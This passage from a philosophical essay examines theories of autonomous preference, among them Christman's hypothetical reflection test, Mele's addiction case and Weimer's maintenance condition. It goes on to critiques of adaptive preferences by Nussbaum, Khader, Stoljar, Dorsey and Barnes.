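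Weimer doubts that this test can separate the ordinary weaver from her psychological twin, whose outlook neurologists implanted. He argues that each twin's response would depend on her present mind. Christman has a partial answer, because the twins would be reflecting on different histories. The same person might be happy to learn that an aunt had influenced her outlook but horrified to learn that neurologists had implanted it.

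But competent neurologists would foresee this and also implant a readiness to feel grateful to them. Christman could count that readiness as a distorting factor, since it guarantees a favourable verdict. But a person could also be naturally easygoing about such things, and a test based on her own reactions ought to respect that. To tell natural tolerance from implanted gratitude, one has to ask where her attitude came from. The verdict would then depend directly on the history of her mind, and the hypothetical test was supposed to make that appeal to history unnecessary.

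### Quante's objection

Quante thinks Christman's test is too easy to pass. People have many attitudes to their own traits besides wholehearted endorsement and deep alienation. They may mildly approve, mildly disapprove, think the trait doesn't matter, or leave the question open. Christman reads Frankfurt as demanding wholehearted endorsement, which few people could meet. Christman's own test excludes only traits that a person rejects so severely that she can't present "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others. A lawyer might find her own ambition faintly disgusting and wish she had less of it, but otherwise function well. She isn't deeply alienated, so her ambition apparently passes. Quante objects that Christman offers no criterion for deciding whether cases like hers should pass.

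He adds that Christman's change achieves less than it seems to, because non-alienation still results from actual or imagined critical self-evaluation. Quante thinks autonomy depends on the capacity to evaluate oneself, which a person exercises just as much when she reaches a negative verdict. On his view, deep alienation undermines autonomy only because it disrupts her ability to act. This is a plausible account of autonomous persons, but it is less plausible for single preferences, since the lawyer can show real independence in condemning her ambition without making the ambition her own.

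Quante's more serious worry concerns the standards that govern imagined reflection. If they come from the person's own psychology, they may have the same defects that produced the preference. But if they come from general assumptions about what people reasonably want, the result no longer depends on who she is.

The alternative he recommends, which gives his paper its title, is to presume that people are autonomous and let others challenge the presumption in a particular case if they have sufficient reasons. Ines wouldn't have to prove anything about her love of weaving. But somebody would still have to decide which challenges succeed. A critic might point out that she could never have afforded the college, and the presumption alone doesn't settle whether that is a good reason to doubt that her preference is autonomous.

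### The cinema audience

The case of the cinema with hidden advertisements entered this debate as a report of a real event, though it works just as well as a thought experiment. Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, places it in New Jersey and mentions a dramatic increase in ice cream sales. Heath (2016), in *How Advertisers Seduce Our Subconscious*, writes that the experiment that made such claims famous in 1957, involving ice cream and Coke, turned out to be a hoax.

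Crisp compares the audience with someone who reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket. The buyer may have no idea why he has the tastes he does, but he wants the jacket for its colour, style and material, and he decides for himself whether he likes it and can afford it. People shown the hidden frames cannot make such a decision. Crisp thinks that telling them about the frames probably wouldn't stop their craving, but that they would no longer accept it.

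Crisp was arguing against Robert Arrington, who held that a desire is autonomous if the person accepts it because it fulfils a second-order desire. Crisp replies that many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. (Audiences welcome a good actor's manipulation as part of the entertainment.) Desires that come purely from hidden persuasion would therefore fail Arrington's own test. Some viewers might say that they don't mind the manipulation, but Crisp suggests that they ought to, and that their not minding may itself be evidence of "profound manipulation". Here he is correcting what people accept rather than relying on it.

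Suppose that during the interval one viewer reads a notice about the hidden frames. She is annoyed, but the evening is hot, she missed supper, and the kiosk sells a pistachio ice cream she has loved for years, so she joins the queue. Suppose instead that she can think of no reason to want ice cream, blames the film for her craving, and stays in her seat. Then Frankfurt and Christman can both say that the craving isn't her own, because she now rejects it much as the unwilling addict rejects his.

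If she joins the queue, the explanation of her preference has changed, as Colburn says, because she can now cite independent reasons. One could say that the old preference has become autonomous, or that a new preference for the same thing has replaced it. If a preference is just a ranking, then she ranked ice cream above going without throughout, and a single preference became autonomous. If the reasons behind a preference are part of what it is, then one preference ended and another began, even though her ranking stayed the same.

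Very little depends on this choice. A formation theorist can approve of the viewer in the queue by saying that she has formed a new preference, this time in an acceptable way, while a reflection theorist can say that her reflection made the old one autonomous. They can still agree about how far to respect what she does at the kiosk.

As with the man learning Welsh, it matters much more whether her reasons would be enough on their own. If a pill removed the induced craving and she immediately lost interest in the pistachio, her reasons were an afterthought, and it would be misleading to say that a new preference had replaced the old one. Frankfurt could still count the craving as hers if she sincerely sides with it, as the willing addict does. Someone who thinks autonomy requires her reasons to affect what she wants would have to disagree.

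### Conferring autonomy and revealing it

The viewer who joins the queue also wanted ice cream before she read the notice. On Christman's test, that earlier preference was already autonomous, assuming she meets his other conditions, because she would not have felt alienated from it if someone had told her about the frames. Reading the notice only revealed this. On a view that requires actual endorsement, her preference became autonomous only once she had thought it over.

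Reflection confers autonomy if a preference becomes the person's own because she reflects on it and endorses it. It reveals autonomy if the preference was already hers and reflection only shows this. The two claims are easy to confuse because a preference that someone examines properly and keeps counts as autonomous on both, but they differ greatly in what they imply about people who haven't examined their preferences.

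Colburn thinks that reflection reveals that a preference was already autonomous, since his endorsement condition requires only a disposition to judge it worthwhile on reflection. If that is enough, Ines was autonomous at sixteen, provided that she would have judged weaving worthwhile, and her reflection in B only confirms it. If autonomy requires actual reflection, most of a person's preferences are not autonomous. A man who has tea instead of coffee, takes the window seat and walks home through the park may never have examined any of these preferences. It would be strange if others owed his choices less respect for that reason.

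Christman retells a story that supports the view that reflection reveals autonomy rather than conferring it. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is married but in love with his cousin Sue. When he reflects, influenced by his Christian upbringing, he decides that he feels only a friend's concern for her, but his jealousy and cold sweats suggest otherwise. Christman uses the story to illustrate the charge that reflection can misrepresent what is most authentic in a person. If endorsement conferred autonomy, Jude's love would not be his own, simply because he does not endorse it. It seems more natural to say that he is mistaken, and he can be mistaken only if there was already a fact about whether the love was his own.

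However, dispositions change. At sixteen, Ines might have been ready to drop weaving if anyone had asked her a hard question about it, and by thirty-five she might not be. On a dispositional view, her preference could have gradually become autonomous without her ever reflecting on it. Reflecting on an attitude can also change it. Christman imagines someone announcing to her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering their relationship. Even if she has decided in its favour, the announcement may unsettle the relationship, and he thinks that a person can unsettle her own commitments in the same way by reconsidering them.

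For Ines in B, reflecting included weeks in a classroom, which gave her new experience. Before those weeks, there may have been no fact about what she would conclude. Colburn notes that people can decide *that* something is valuable, or decide *to* pursue a project and thereby make its success valuable. When Ines discovers how much she would miss the loom, she learns something that was probably true all along. But if both lives still look good to her at the end and she chooses weaving, her choice settles a question that was open. It seems most plausible that a disposition is enough to make everyday preferences autonomous, and that reflection confers autonomy when the person's disposition was unsettled or would not have supported the preference.

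### Ines again

In variant A, Ines never reflects on her work. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, her love of weaving is her own only if she wants it to move her. She could want this without any formal review, but if she has never taken any attitude to her love of weaving, she hasn't yet made it her own. She presumably has the capacity that Dworkin described in 1988, so she is an autonomous person even though she hasn't used that capacity here. For Christman, whether her preference is autonomous depends on how she would react if she thought about why she never considered teaching, including what the college would have cost. It is autonomous if she wouldn't mind, but not if she would feel cheated and come to hate weaving. On his view, two women could therefore weave with equal contentment all their lives, though only one of them had an autonomous preference for it.

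In B, she meets Frankfurt's condition if she now wants her love of weaving to guide her, and Dworkin's if nothing has subverted her judgement. Her appraisal is also the kind Bruckner looks for. But Christman asks about the history of her preference, and she has been examining the two jobs. She could have spent all those weeks in the classroom without wondering why she never thought of teaching at sixteen. She would probably take the answer calmly, since she always knew how far away the college was, but her reflection hasn't established that she would.

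In variant C, Ines endorses weaving just as firmly, which satisfies Frankfurt's condition. Dworkin would ask whether her upbringing subverted her critical faculties or improved them, and teaching a child the rule that honest work leaves behind something you can hold doesn't obviously do either. Christman would ask whether she was free to question the rule. If her family punished such questions, her present endorsement counts for little. If the questions never came up, she can ask them now, and his test applies to the rule as well as to the weaving. Suppose she realises that everybody who taught her the rule made cloth for a living. If she would still believe the rule, her preference passes Christman's test. If the discovery would turn her against it, her preference passes only if she has some other reason for turning down the college.

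## Views that also require continuing control over a preference

Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain effects at first hand. She works at it until her desire for the drug is irresistible. She then becomes convinced that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised, and judges that it would be best to get rid of the desire at once, but she can't.

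Mele devised this case in reply to Christman's 1991 model, on which a desire's autonomy depends only on how it developed. Because Alice planned the whole thing, the model implies that her desire for heroin is still autonomous, which Mele finds plainly wrong. According to Weimer, Mele thinks a self-governing Alice would drop the desire, since she judges that best. On a continuing-control view, a preference is autonomous only if the person can still revise or drop it in some such way.

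### Three questions about one preference

Mele distinguishes whether a person developed a preference autonomously, whether she autonomously possesses it now, and whether she is autonomous with regard to its influence on what she does. Only the first is true of Alice. Someone can also have no control over whether he has a desire but complete control over whether he acts on it. For example, a man who hasn't smoked for ten years might still want a cigarette every morning, though he would gladly stop wanting one.

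On the third question, Mele (1993) requires that the person be able both to act on the desire and to refrain from acting on it. If she lacks either ability, this must not thwart any rational judgement of hers about what to do. The former smoker meets this condition, but Alice doesn't, because she can't refrain and thinks she should. Mele later required more. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes a King George who wants only what is best for his kingdom but gets all his information from advisers who systematically lie to him, so that whatever he decrees makes them richer. George acts on his desire and has no wish to do otherwise, yet Mele denies that he rules autonomously.

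Weimer disagrees about George. He compares George with a fourteenth-century alchemist who reasons carefully from the best books available but will never turn lead into gold. Weimer argues that the alchemist directs his own life, so George does too and lacks only success. The comparison seems a little hasty, because the advisers choose their lies to produce particular decrees, while nobody is using the alchemist's mistakes to steer him. Whether or not Weimer is right, George's concern for his kingdom is his own, however badly it serves him. Christman would go further and treat success in action as a matter of freedom rather than autonomy. Whether a preference belongs to the person who has it depends mainly on the answers to Mele's first two questions, and the dispute over Alice is about how those questions are related.

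### Measuring autonomy once or continuously

Richard Arneson distinguishes two ways of measuring autonomy. The "global" method measures it only when the preference forms, so a preference that developed autonomously remains autonomous for as long as it lasts. The "aggregative" method also requires the person to be maintaining the preference autonomously at the time in question. Christman's original model was global, and Alice is a counterexample to any global view because her desire formed about as well as a desire can.

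Christman's fourth condition, which he added in 1993, does exclude Alice, because she wants heroin but also wants to stop wanting it.

Lack of control may matter more than conflict, though. Mele imagines a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and feels a brief, weak desire not to run. Spectators have played this trick on her before, so she has a policy of ignoring shouts, and she runs. Her conflicting desire did not make her running less autonomous. Mele says the case might be significantly different if she had judged it best not to run but been unable to control her desire to start. This suggests that Alice's trouble is less that her two desires clash than that she cannot act on her judgement about which one to give up.

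In a note in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) suggests that defects of motivation have more to do with positive freedom, a person's power to put her desires to good effect, than with autonomy. Alice does lack the power to act on her desire to be clean. But her craving for heroin also moves her against her will, which is the kind of problem that autonomy is supposed to be about. If we called her merely unfree, her desire for heroin would still count as autonomous.

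### Mele's two accounts of possession

Mele's own condition in 1993 was that a person autonomously possesses a desire during some period only if one of two things is true:

- she can shed the desire during that period; or
- she can't shed it, but she doesn't rationally judge during that period that it would be best to.

On Mele's condition, Alice is not autonomous with respect to the desire once she has changed her mind, which is the intended result. The result for the weeks before is stranger. The desire was already irresistible then, but she satisfies the second clause because she hadn't yet judged that she should be rid of it. Her autonomy therefore ends on the day she wants to stop. It seems more natural to say that it ended when stopping became impossible, just as a driver loses control of a car when the brakes fail and not when she first presses the pedal. Weimer restates the condition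 in this more natural way, requiring that she be able to shed the desire if she were to judge that she should, which is a stronger requirement than Mele's.

In 1995, Mele took a different approach to possession: he required authentic possession for autonomous possession. Someone who is compelled to have an attitude does not possess it authentically. In Mele's sense, a person is compelled to have an attitude if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, including those for assessing and revising her values, and if the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. She is practically unable to shed an attitude when nothing she could voluntarily do would put her in a position to shed it, and nothing else is going to put her there either. Mele makes exceptions for people who arranged the bypassing themselves and for people whose earlier attitudes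 would support identifying with the new one, provided that those earlier attitudes weren't unsheddable implants as well.

Compulsion in this sense applies to the psychological twin whom neurologists turned into a weaver, provided that they did the job thoroughly, but not to Alice. Her capacities for self-control produced her addiction, so they weren't bypassed, and she isn't compelled however hard the drug is to resist. Weimer points out that Mele's 1995 account therefore gives no reason to call her desire nonautonomous, although Mele retells her story in the same book to show that a well-formed desire can become nonautonomous. The account can give that verdict only if Mele adds a requirement about the present.

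### Weimer's maintenance condition

The simplest control requirement would count any attitude a person can't shed as nonautonomous. Weimer rejects this, citing Martin Luther, who supposedly told the Diet of Worms that he could do no other. Luther couldn't have abandoned his convictions that day, but that hardly shows they weren't his. The same is true of Mele's example of a father so devoted to his children that he couldn't stop caring about them if he tried.

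Luther and the father satisfy Mele's 1993 condition, since neither thinks he should change. Weimer objects that too many others satisfy it as well. He imagines Beth, who ran the same experiment as Alice. Beth has exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, and could easily give up heroin if she judged it best. But the drug prevents her from forming that judgement, so she is as stuck as Alice. She never wonders whether to stop, and if she tried to think about it, she would either lose her train of thought or conclude, irrationally, that she had everything under control.

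So a person must also be able to recognise when a preference needs rethinking. For this half of his condition, Weimer borrows from Arneson, who holds that an autonomous person chooses a plan of life after critical reflection and stays disposed to review it if disturbing or unexpected evidence turns up. On Arneson's view, the person decides how much evidence should trigger a review and must be ready to reconsider that decision if surprising evidence calls it into question.

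Weimer applies this to single attitudes instead of whole lives, requires that the review be rational, and drops the idea that people set their own triggers. Suppose Alice decides to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. Then it emerges that the experiment is far more dangerous than anyone thought. This is no evidence that her husband is unreliable, so it doesn't obviously count against her decision to rely on him. Yet it would be absurd if the autonomy of her craving survived the news just because he hadn't spoken. Weimer concludes that one should ask directly whether the evidence calls for a review of the craving. The condition he arrives at has two parts. A preference is autonomous only if:

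- the person is disposed and able to review it rationally, should disturbing or unexpected evidence show the need; and
- she can shed it, should the review lead her to judge rationally that this would be best.

Beth fails the first part and Alice the second. The condition doesn't require constant or even frequent reflection. People can run on "auto pilot" for years, in Weimer's phrase, as long as they would resume control when something called for it. Whether something calls for it also depends on the person's past. Luther could dismiss an argument for indulgences that he had already considered and rejected, but a reformer who had never heard the argument might have to think it through.

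Weimer doesn't say how strong evidence must be to require a review. If a nun's brother sends her a book attacking her faith and she puts it in a drawer, he may say that she can't face the evidence, while she may say that the book contains nothing new. Arneson would have let her decide, at least at first, how strong the evidence must be. Weimer's objective standard gives the right answer about Alice's husband, but it also gives critics more room to declare other people's convictions nonautonomous.

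The second part of the condition is harder to defend than the first. In another of Mele's stories, CIA agents convince the devoted father that they will destroy his children's lives unless he uproots his parental values, and that the children will flourish if he does. Weimer says that if the father sees that he should stop caring and can't, he is in Alice's position. Few parents could stop caring. Since the condition concerns what a person could do if the need arose, it seems to imply that hardly any parent's love is autonomous, even if the parent never faces such a threat. That can't be right, and Weimer doesn't want to say it about the original father. Weimer could limit the condition to evidence that a person might realistically encounter. Even so, an inability to stop loving one's children seems different from an inability to stop craving heroin, and the two-part condition doesn't explain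 the difference.

Frankfurt would say that the father wholeheartedly endorses his love while Alice rejects her craving. Views that rely on endorsement can handle Alice's case without mentioning control, and Christman's 2009 conditions, which include a general capacity for critical reflection, probably exclude Beth too. The remaining dispute is whether someone who thinks clearly about a preference and is glad of it must also be able to give it up. Christman denies this, because people are often in states that they couldn't revise without great pain or outside help. He seems right about the father. But the demand for control is more persuasive for a craving that would persist whatever the person concluded, because her approval makes no difference to whether she has it.

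### Gaining control later

Alice's case shows that a preference can start out autonomous and stop being so. It doesn't follow that a badly formed preference can become autonomous when the person gains control over it. Suppose the neurologists' implant loosens after some years, so that the woman who once wanted to go to sea could now give up her love of weaving. On Mele's 1995 account, she is no longer compelled to have it, since compulsion requires both the bypassing and the inability to shed the result. But the account makes freedom from compulsion only a necessary condition of authentic possession, and authentic possession only a necessary condition of autonomy, so it leaves open whether other obstacles remain.

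Some evidence suggests that Mele would count this as enough in at least one kind of case. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) recalls Athena, a character from his 1995 book who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values. She had no part in developing any of them, but she can shed each one easily. Mele held that, other things being equal, there is "no bar" to her possessing them autonomously. (He has never committed himself to the claim that such a being is possible.) If he is right, a person can hold a value autonomously without having taken part in forming it.

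Unlike Athena, however, the would-be sailor had earlier values to overwrite. Mele treats this difference as serious for moral responsibility. He argues that people aren't responsible for an action if very recent manipulation, without their consent, reversed long-standing values for which they were responsible and made the action attractive to them. This holds even if they could have acted otherwise, provided the only values contributing to that ability came from the manipulation. Responsibility for an action isn't the same as autonomy with respect to a preference, but the point carries over well. If the implanted weaver can give up weaving only because the neurologists also gave her a taste for novelty, her control comes from the same source as the preference it is supposed to make her own.

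Mele's condition includes the words "very recent", which leaves room for the weaver to recover. Ten years later she may have trained apprentices, hurt her wrists, lived through a winter without orders, and formed her own views about these experiences. Her ability to give up weaving would then depend partly on experiences and views that nobody implanted.

In 2009, Weimer allowed that a brainwashed person might well meet his maintenance condition. He presumed that autonomous development would still be necessary and that a complete theory would combine the two. Taken strictly, this means that a preference that did not develop autonomously cannot become autonomous later, since present control cannot change how it developed. His later view appears less strict. In *Autonomy and History* (2014), he revises Mele's account and argues that many autonomous desires lack proper origins and that a desire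 can become one's own in more than one way.

Weimer was partly answering Mikhail Valdman's *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* (2011), which argues that autonomy depends on whether a person has engaged with a desire in the right way, not on how the desire arose. As Weimer describes the theory, a person makes a desire her own by deliberating and deciding that it is worth keeping and acting on. Repair is then possible for anyone, but only through actual deliberation. Weimer finds this too demanding because it would disqualify many desires that seem perfectly autonomous. Walsh's *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (2023) also allows for repair. It holds that a woman's deference to her husband can be autonomous if she is competent and the choice connects with her own values "at its inception and / or its continuation". The "or" implies that this connection can come later.

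The disagreement looks smaller if one distinguishes having control from using it. Suppose the implant loosens at noon while the weaver is asleep. It would be odd to say that her love of weaving became her own at that moment. She still has it only because of what the neurologists did, and her new ability to drop it has played no part. If she wakes up, thinks about the sea, and decides to go on weaving for reasons that would now be enough by themselves, it is much more plausible that the preference is hers. A taste picked up in an ordinary childhood seems to need less to become one's own. Nobody overrode the child's wishes in giving it to her, so being able to drop it later may be enough.

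### Ines when the college opens

Nothing overrode Ines's wishes when she took up weaving at sixteen. At most, the preference formed without much help from her powers of judgement, and if she could drop it at thirty-five, she isn't compelled to have it in Mele's sense. The new college makes teaching a realistic option, though it doesn't itself give her the ability to drop her preference for weaving. On Weimer's condition, unexpected news of this kind would call for a review of that preference.

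In variant A, where she never reflects, she can therefore maintain her preference autonomously all her life, provided that she would have taken such news seriously and could have acted on her conclusion. In B she does take it seriously. Her weeks in the classroom show that she can review the preference, but not that she could have got rid of it, because her review favoured weaving. Suppose the review had gone the other way, and she had become a teacher while still wishing every morning that she were at the loom. Like the former smoker, she would control whether she acted on her love of weaving but not whether she had it. It would be harsh to call her a victim of it, unless she also thought that she would be better off without the wish and couldn't get rid of it.

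In variant C, the verdict depends on how Ines treats her rule that honest work leaves behind something you can hold. While she is considering the college, a neighbour whom the village teacher taught to read shows her the letters he now writes to his daughter. If Ines has already thought about such cases and decided that they don't count, she can dismiss this one without thinking it through again. But if it is new to her and she is unable to ask whether it bears on the rule, she fails the first part of Weimer's condition, however sincerely she endorses her work.

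## Views on which content or circumstances matter more than history

Vasanti, the woman in Martha Nussbaum's account who stayed with a violent husband, might pass every test described so far. She could know exactly how her upbringing taught her to put up with beatings, accept that upbringing calmly, and be able to change her mind if she received disturbing news. Something would still have gone badly wrong. Several philosophers think the problem lies in what she is putting up with, or in how few other options she had, and that the history of her preference matters much less.

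### Contentment with deprivation

Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen came to the subject by studying poverty. A government that judged its policies by people's satisfaction would rate them highly wherever people had learned to expect very little. Sen's examples include a landless labourer and a housewife whose husband dominates her, who take pleasure in small mercies because they could hardly carry on otherwise. Satisfaction depends partly on the gap between what someone has and what she hopes for, and long deprivation can close that gap by lowering her hopes. Her contentment may be real, but it is poor evidence that she has lost little. Sen and Nussbaum prefer to ask what people are able to do and be.

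Elster had made a similar complaint about utilitarianism. Nussbaum thinks his diagnosis leaves something out, as Natalie Stoljar explains in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). A short man who gives up on professional basketball and a woman with a weak voice who stops hoping to sing opera have both fitted their wants to their options, but neither needs rescuing. Nussbaum concludes that distinguishing these cases from Vasanti's requires a theory of justice and of the central human goods. Vasanti no longer wants something she has a right to, whereas nobody has a right to sing opera.

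The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) summarises Nussbaum's list of such goods, which includes health, food, shelter, mobility, the use of one's senses and reason, close attachments, and play. If a person's contentment cannot show that she has enough, a standard such as this list has to, and a critic who rejects an item on the list will reject the verdicts that rely on it.

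The philosopher H. E. Baber doubts that Vasanti has the preference at all. People choose between bundles of options, and Vasanti chose a home with beatings over the street without them. It doesn't follow that she preferred being beaten, since she would gladly have taken a home without beatings if anyone had offered her one. Baber reads the fox in the same way. The fox still wants grapes and would eat them if a bunch fell at his feet, but he would rather be calm than frustrated, so he pretends to himself that he doesn't want them.

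This seems right about Vasanti, who called the violence painful and bad, but it doesn't cover everyone. Stoljar cites reports from an American town where a factory closed and many wives became the main earners. Both the wives and their husbands still regarded the husband as head of the household. Since the preference persisted after their circumstances changed, it wasn't just a way of coping with those circumstances.

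### Khader's definition

Serene Khader agrees with Nussbaum that some preferences are bad for the people who have them, and that outsiders may sometimes try to change them. She calls these preferences inappropriately adaptive. On her definition, a preference is of this kind if:

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
- she formed it in conditions that hinder basic flourishing;
- she would be likely to change it if she scrutinised it and her conditions improved.

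Khader wants a conception of basic flourishing that is "minimal, vague and cross-culturally acceptable", so that she doesn't condemn a way of life merely because it is unfamiliar. A monk who fasts after growing up with plenty of food doesn't meet the second condition of her definition, even if he becomes very thin. Neither does a mountaineer who knows the death rate on her peak.

Stoljar words the third condition differently, asking whether the person would have formed the preference in better conditions. The two versions can give different results. For example, a man who grew up in a famine might eat so little that it damages his health, and still do so after thirty years of full shops. He would never have formed the habit if food had been plentiful, but he keeps it even when he has plenty of food and has thought about the habit. His preference is inappropriately adaptive on Stoljar's wording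 but not on the version in the list, which gives more weight to what a person does once she has a real alternative.

The definition mentions history, but it doesn't require anything to have gone wrong in the person's mind. This matters for one of Khader's main examples, the women in South Asia who go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat. Such preferences can have religious support. Khader quotes an elderly Javanese woman who remembered learning as a child that women had to discipline themselves because they were superior to men, who weren't capable of it. A woman who goes hungry for such reasons may have thought hard about her values and stand by them completely. Khader infers that she would pass tests of autonomy based on critical reflection, even though she is starving herself.

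Khader also has practical reasons for not calling such preferences failures of autonomy. Mothers who want genital cutting for their daughters often want the girls to be able to marry and belong to the community. If an aid worker assumes that these mothers have never thought for themselves, she may offer them lessons in critical thinking when they need another way for their daughters to marry. Khader worries even more about coercion, since an official who decides that a group of women lack autonomy has removed what liberals regard as the main obstacle to coercing them. Khader imagines, for example, a policy that refuses poor women health care until they stop starving themselves.

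### Stoljar and adequate options

Stoljar agrees that the definition of an adaptive preference shouldn't mention autonomy. But she argues that many of the adaptive preferences that worry feminists do impair autonomy, including on theories that claim to be neutral about values.

Christman's theory is one of these, and she thinks his test of alienation gives the wrong results by itself. A woman whose mother taught her that men should lead and women should serve will usually think it proper that her mother taught her this, so learning where her preferences came from won't alienate her from them. While the fox wanted the grapes, his wish frustrated him and he was alienated from it. Once he stops wanting them, he feels no alienation, so by this test the sour-grapes mechanism seems to have made him more autonomous.

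To avoid this, Christman can count too little exposure to alternatives among his distorting factors. Stoljar replies that he then has to say how much is too little. Never having heard of deep-sea welding doesn't matter to a girl's autonomy, but never having heard of women earning their own money probably does. To explain the difference, Christman needs a view about which alternatives people ought to have, and his theory would then no longer be neutral.

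Joseph Raz holds that an autonomous person needs a range of morally acceptable options as well as a sound mind and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a woman alone on an island with a wild animal that hunts her. She has excellent mental powers, and she plans carefully and makes choices all day, but the need to avoid the animal governs every choice. On Raz's view, her circumstances keep her from leading an autonomous life.

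Khader objects that Raz would have to call a bullfighter's choice nonautonomous, because bullfighting is dangerous and doesn't fit with flourishing. Stoljar answers that this is a misreading. On Raz's view, autonomy depends on what else the person could have done, so a bullfighter who could have become a baker or a lawyer chooses autonomously even if he chooses badly, though his autonomy has less value in this case. The same reasoning applies to women like Vasanti, whom some writers defend as rational bargainers. She may have used her intelligence to pick the best option she had, but if all her options were terrible, she was not governing her life.

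Options can be inadequate in rich countries too. Ann Cudd describes couples in a labour market that pays women less than men. When a child arrives, it makes financial sense for the mother to stay at home. But when thousands of mothers do this, employers come to expect women to leave, and they make worse offers to the next generation. Each mother decides deliberately, so these preferences aren't adaptive in the way the fox's is. Stoljar includes them because the women have less freedom to do otherwise than men. Autonomy comes in degrees, and on her view theirs is lower.

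Stoljar answers Khader's fear of coercion by arguing that a lack of autonomy doesn't by itself permit anyone to use force. Refusing hungry women health care to make them more autonomous would destroy some of the autonomy they still have. She adds that even if a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood transfusions because of indoctrination, nobody may force him to change his religion. She accepts non-coercive measures, such as information campaigns and incentives, and thinks justice may even require some of them.

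She is right that the inference to coercion fails, but she gives up some of the protection that Khader wanted to keep. She allows that a forced transfusion may be justifiable as a last resort to prevent harm, and a woman who is starving herself is coming to harm. If officials regard the woman's decision as autonomous, they need a very strong reason to override it. If they don't, the woman is protected mostly by the likelihood that force would backfire, which it sometimes wouldn't.

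### Dorsey's argument that adaptation explains nothing

Nussbaum, Khader and Stoljar each try to explain what is wrong with certain adaptive preferences, but each points to something other than adaptation. Philosophers have treated adaptive preferences as a reason to revise their theories of morality, justice and the personal good. Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that if the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He leaves open whether they are problematic.

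Someone who thinks a certain adaptive preference is bad must explain why. Saying only that the person came to want what she could get is not enough, because that is also true of the injured runner who took up swimming and the short man who gave up basketball. Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences relies on cases like these. An explanation that adds something, such as harm, ignorance or injustice, may well succeed. But preferences that never adapted to anything can have the added feature too, and they will be just as bad.

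Imagine two sisters-in-law who live in the same house. Both prefer to eat last and leave the best food for the men, and both are losing weight at the same rate. Leela grew up in a home where the girls never got enough to eat. As a child she wanted an equal share, but after some years she stopped wanting it. Radha's family had plenty of food and let her eat whatever she liked. She took up the practice at nineteen because she admired it in a devotional book.

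Leela's preference is adaptive and Radha's isn't, yet the hunger harms them equally. If the problem is a belief that women matter less than men, Radha could have learned it from the book as thoroughly as Leela learned it from going hungry. Leela's parents treated her unfairly, and nobody treated Radha unfairly. But Leela would have had the same complaint against her parents if she had stayed hungry and resentful and never adapted, so the injustice lies in how they shared out the food.

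Elster's original point is harder to fit into the dilemma. If Leela's father defends the small portions by saying that she doesn't want more, his defence is worthless, because the small portions are the reason she doesn't. Adaptation does seem to explain what is wrong with this defence. But suppose Radha's father had slipped the devotional book into her room to save on groceries. He couldn't defend himself by citing her wishes either, even though she had plenty of food available throughout. Both defences fail because the man citing the preference produced it for his own benefit, and restricting someone's options is only one way to do that.

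So Dorsey's argument seems to survive the test. It also challenges Khader's definition, which includes Leela and leaves out Radha, though Radha is just as hungry. Khader could answer that her definition is meant to pick out people whom an aid agency might help by improving their conditions. Having enough food might change Leela's mind, whereas Radha has already had enough food in the past. That is a good reason to treat the two women differently, but it concerns what would help them, not what is wrong with their preferences.

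Adaptation can still be relevant as evidence under this argument. A doctor who hears that a patient grew up beside a lead smelter will order a blood test, even though living there isn't an illness and the patient may be fine. Similarly, if some options were closed to a contented person, that is a reason to check whether they have gone without something important, though they may not have.

### Barnes and the dismissal of satisfied people

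People who suspect that a preference is adaptive often don't check whether it is. Elizabeth Barnes's book *The Minority Body* (2016) discusses this problem in the case of physically disabled people who say that their lives are good. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*, Barnes holds that physical disability is neutral with respect to a person's overall well-being, so being disabled is simply having a minority body. She treats disabled people's own accounts as important evidence. Her opponents reply that these people are like the fox in the fable, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

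Sen used such reports differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was among those who found it absurd that disabled people could be as well off as everyone else, and who concluded that theories measuring well-being by subjective states must be wrong.

Barnes objects that this kind of reasoning assumes what it needs to show. An outsider believes that disability makes life worse, and a blind woman tells him that her life is going well. He decides that she has adapted to something bad and discounts what she told him. No testimony could change his mind, because he uses that belief to decide which testimony to ignore. If the dispute is about whether disability is bad, he needs independent evidence that it is.

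Barnes also thinks the damage goes beyond individual conversations. In a passage that Liberal Currents' *Disability and Hermeneutical Injustice* quotes, she says a society's shared assumptions about a group can make it hard for its members to understand or express their own experience. Nussbaum could use this point, since a woman in Vasanti's position may also lack the words for what is happening to her. But then the remedy would be to listen to her and help her find those words, not to discount what she says now.

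The surveys partly support Barnes. Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people expect. However, a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, discussed in the Stanford entry, found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate theirs, and much lower with certain disabilities. Hiller doubts that discrimination accounts for the whole difference. He also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. This evidence makes it hard to treat a satisfied disabled person as self-deceived, though it doesn't establish that disability makes no difference to well-being on average.

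"Adaptation" also covers several different processes. If a man loses his sight and learns Braille, he can read again, which every theory counts as a gain. If he instead gradually stops minding that he can't read, he has gained only on theories that count satisfaction or the fulfilment of desires. The fox adapts in the second way, and critics often talk as if every disabled person did. Connie Panzarino, whom the entry quotes, wrote at forty-two that she was mostly paralysed, ran her own psychotherapy practice, owned her home, and took her blender out to dinner with friends so that she could eat lobster. Lowered expectations can't explain this away, because she is describing what she does.

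Critics of Barnes can accept all this and still look for independent evidence. Daniel Brock argues that serious disabilities block some valuable activities and so leave people with less room to direct their own lives, however satisfied they are. This argument is at least about what people can do, but it depends on how one describes the goods. Nussbaum's early lists required the use of all five senses, which meant that no blind or deaf person could flourish. Since about 2000 she has asked only that people be able to use the senses, to imagine and to think. Disabled people who said that their lives were going well were right about something that her earlier list got wrong.

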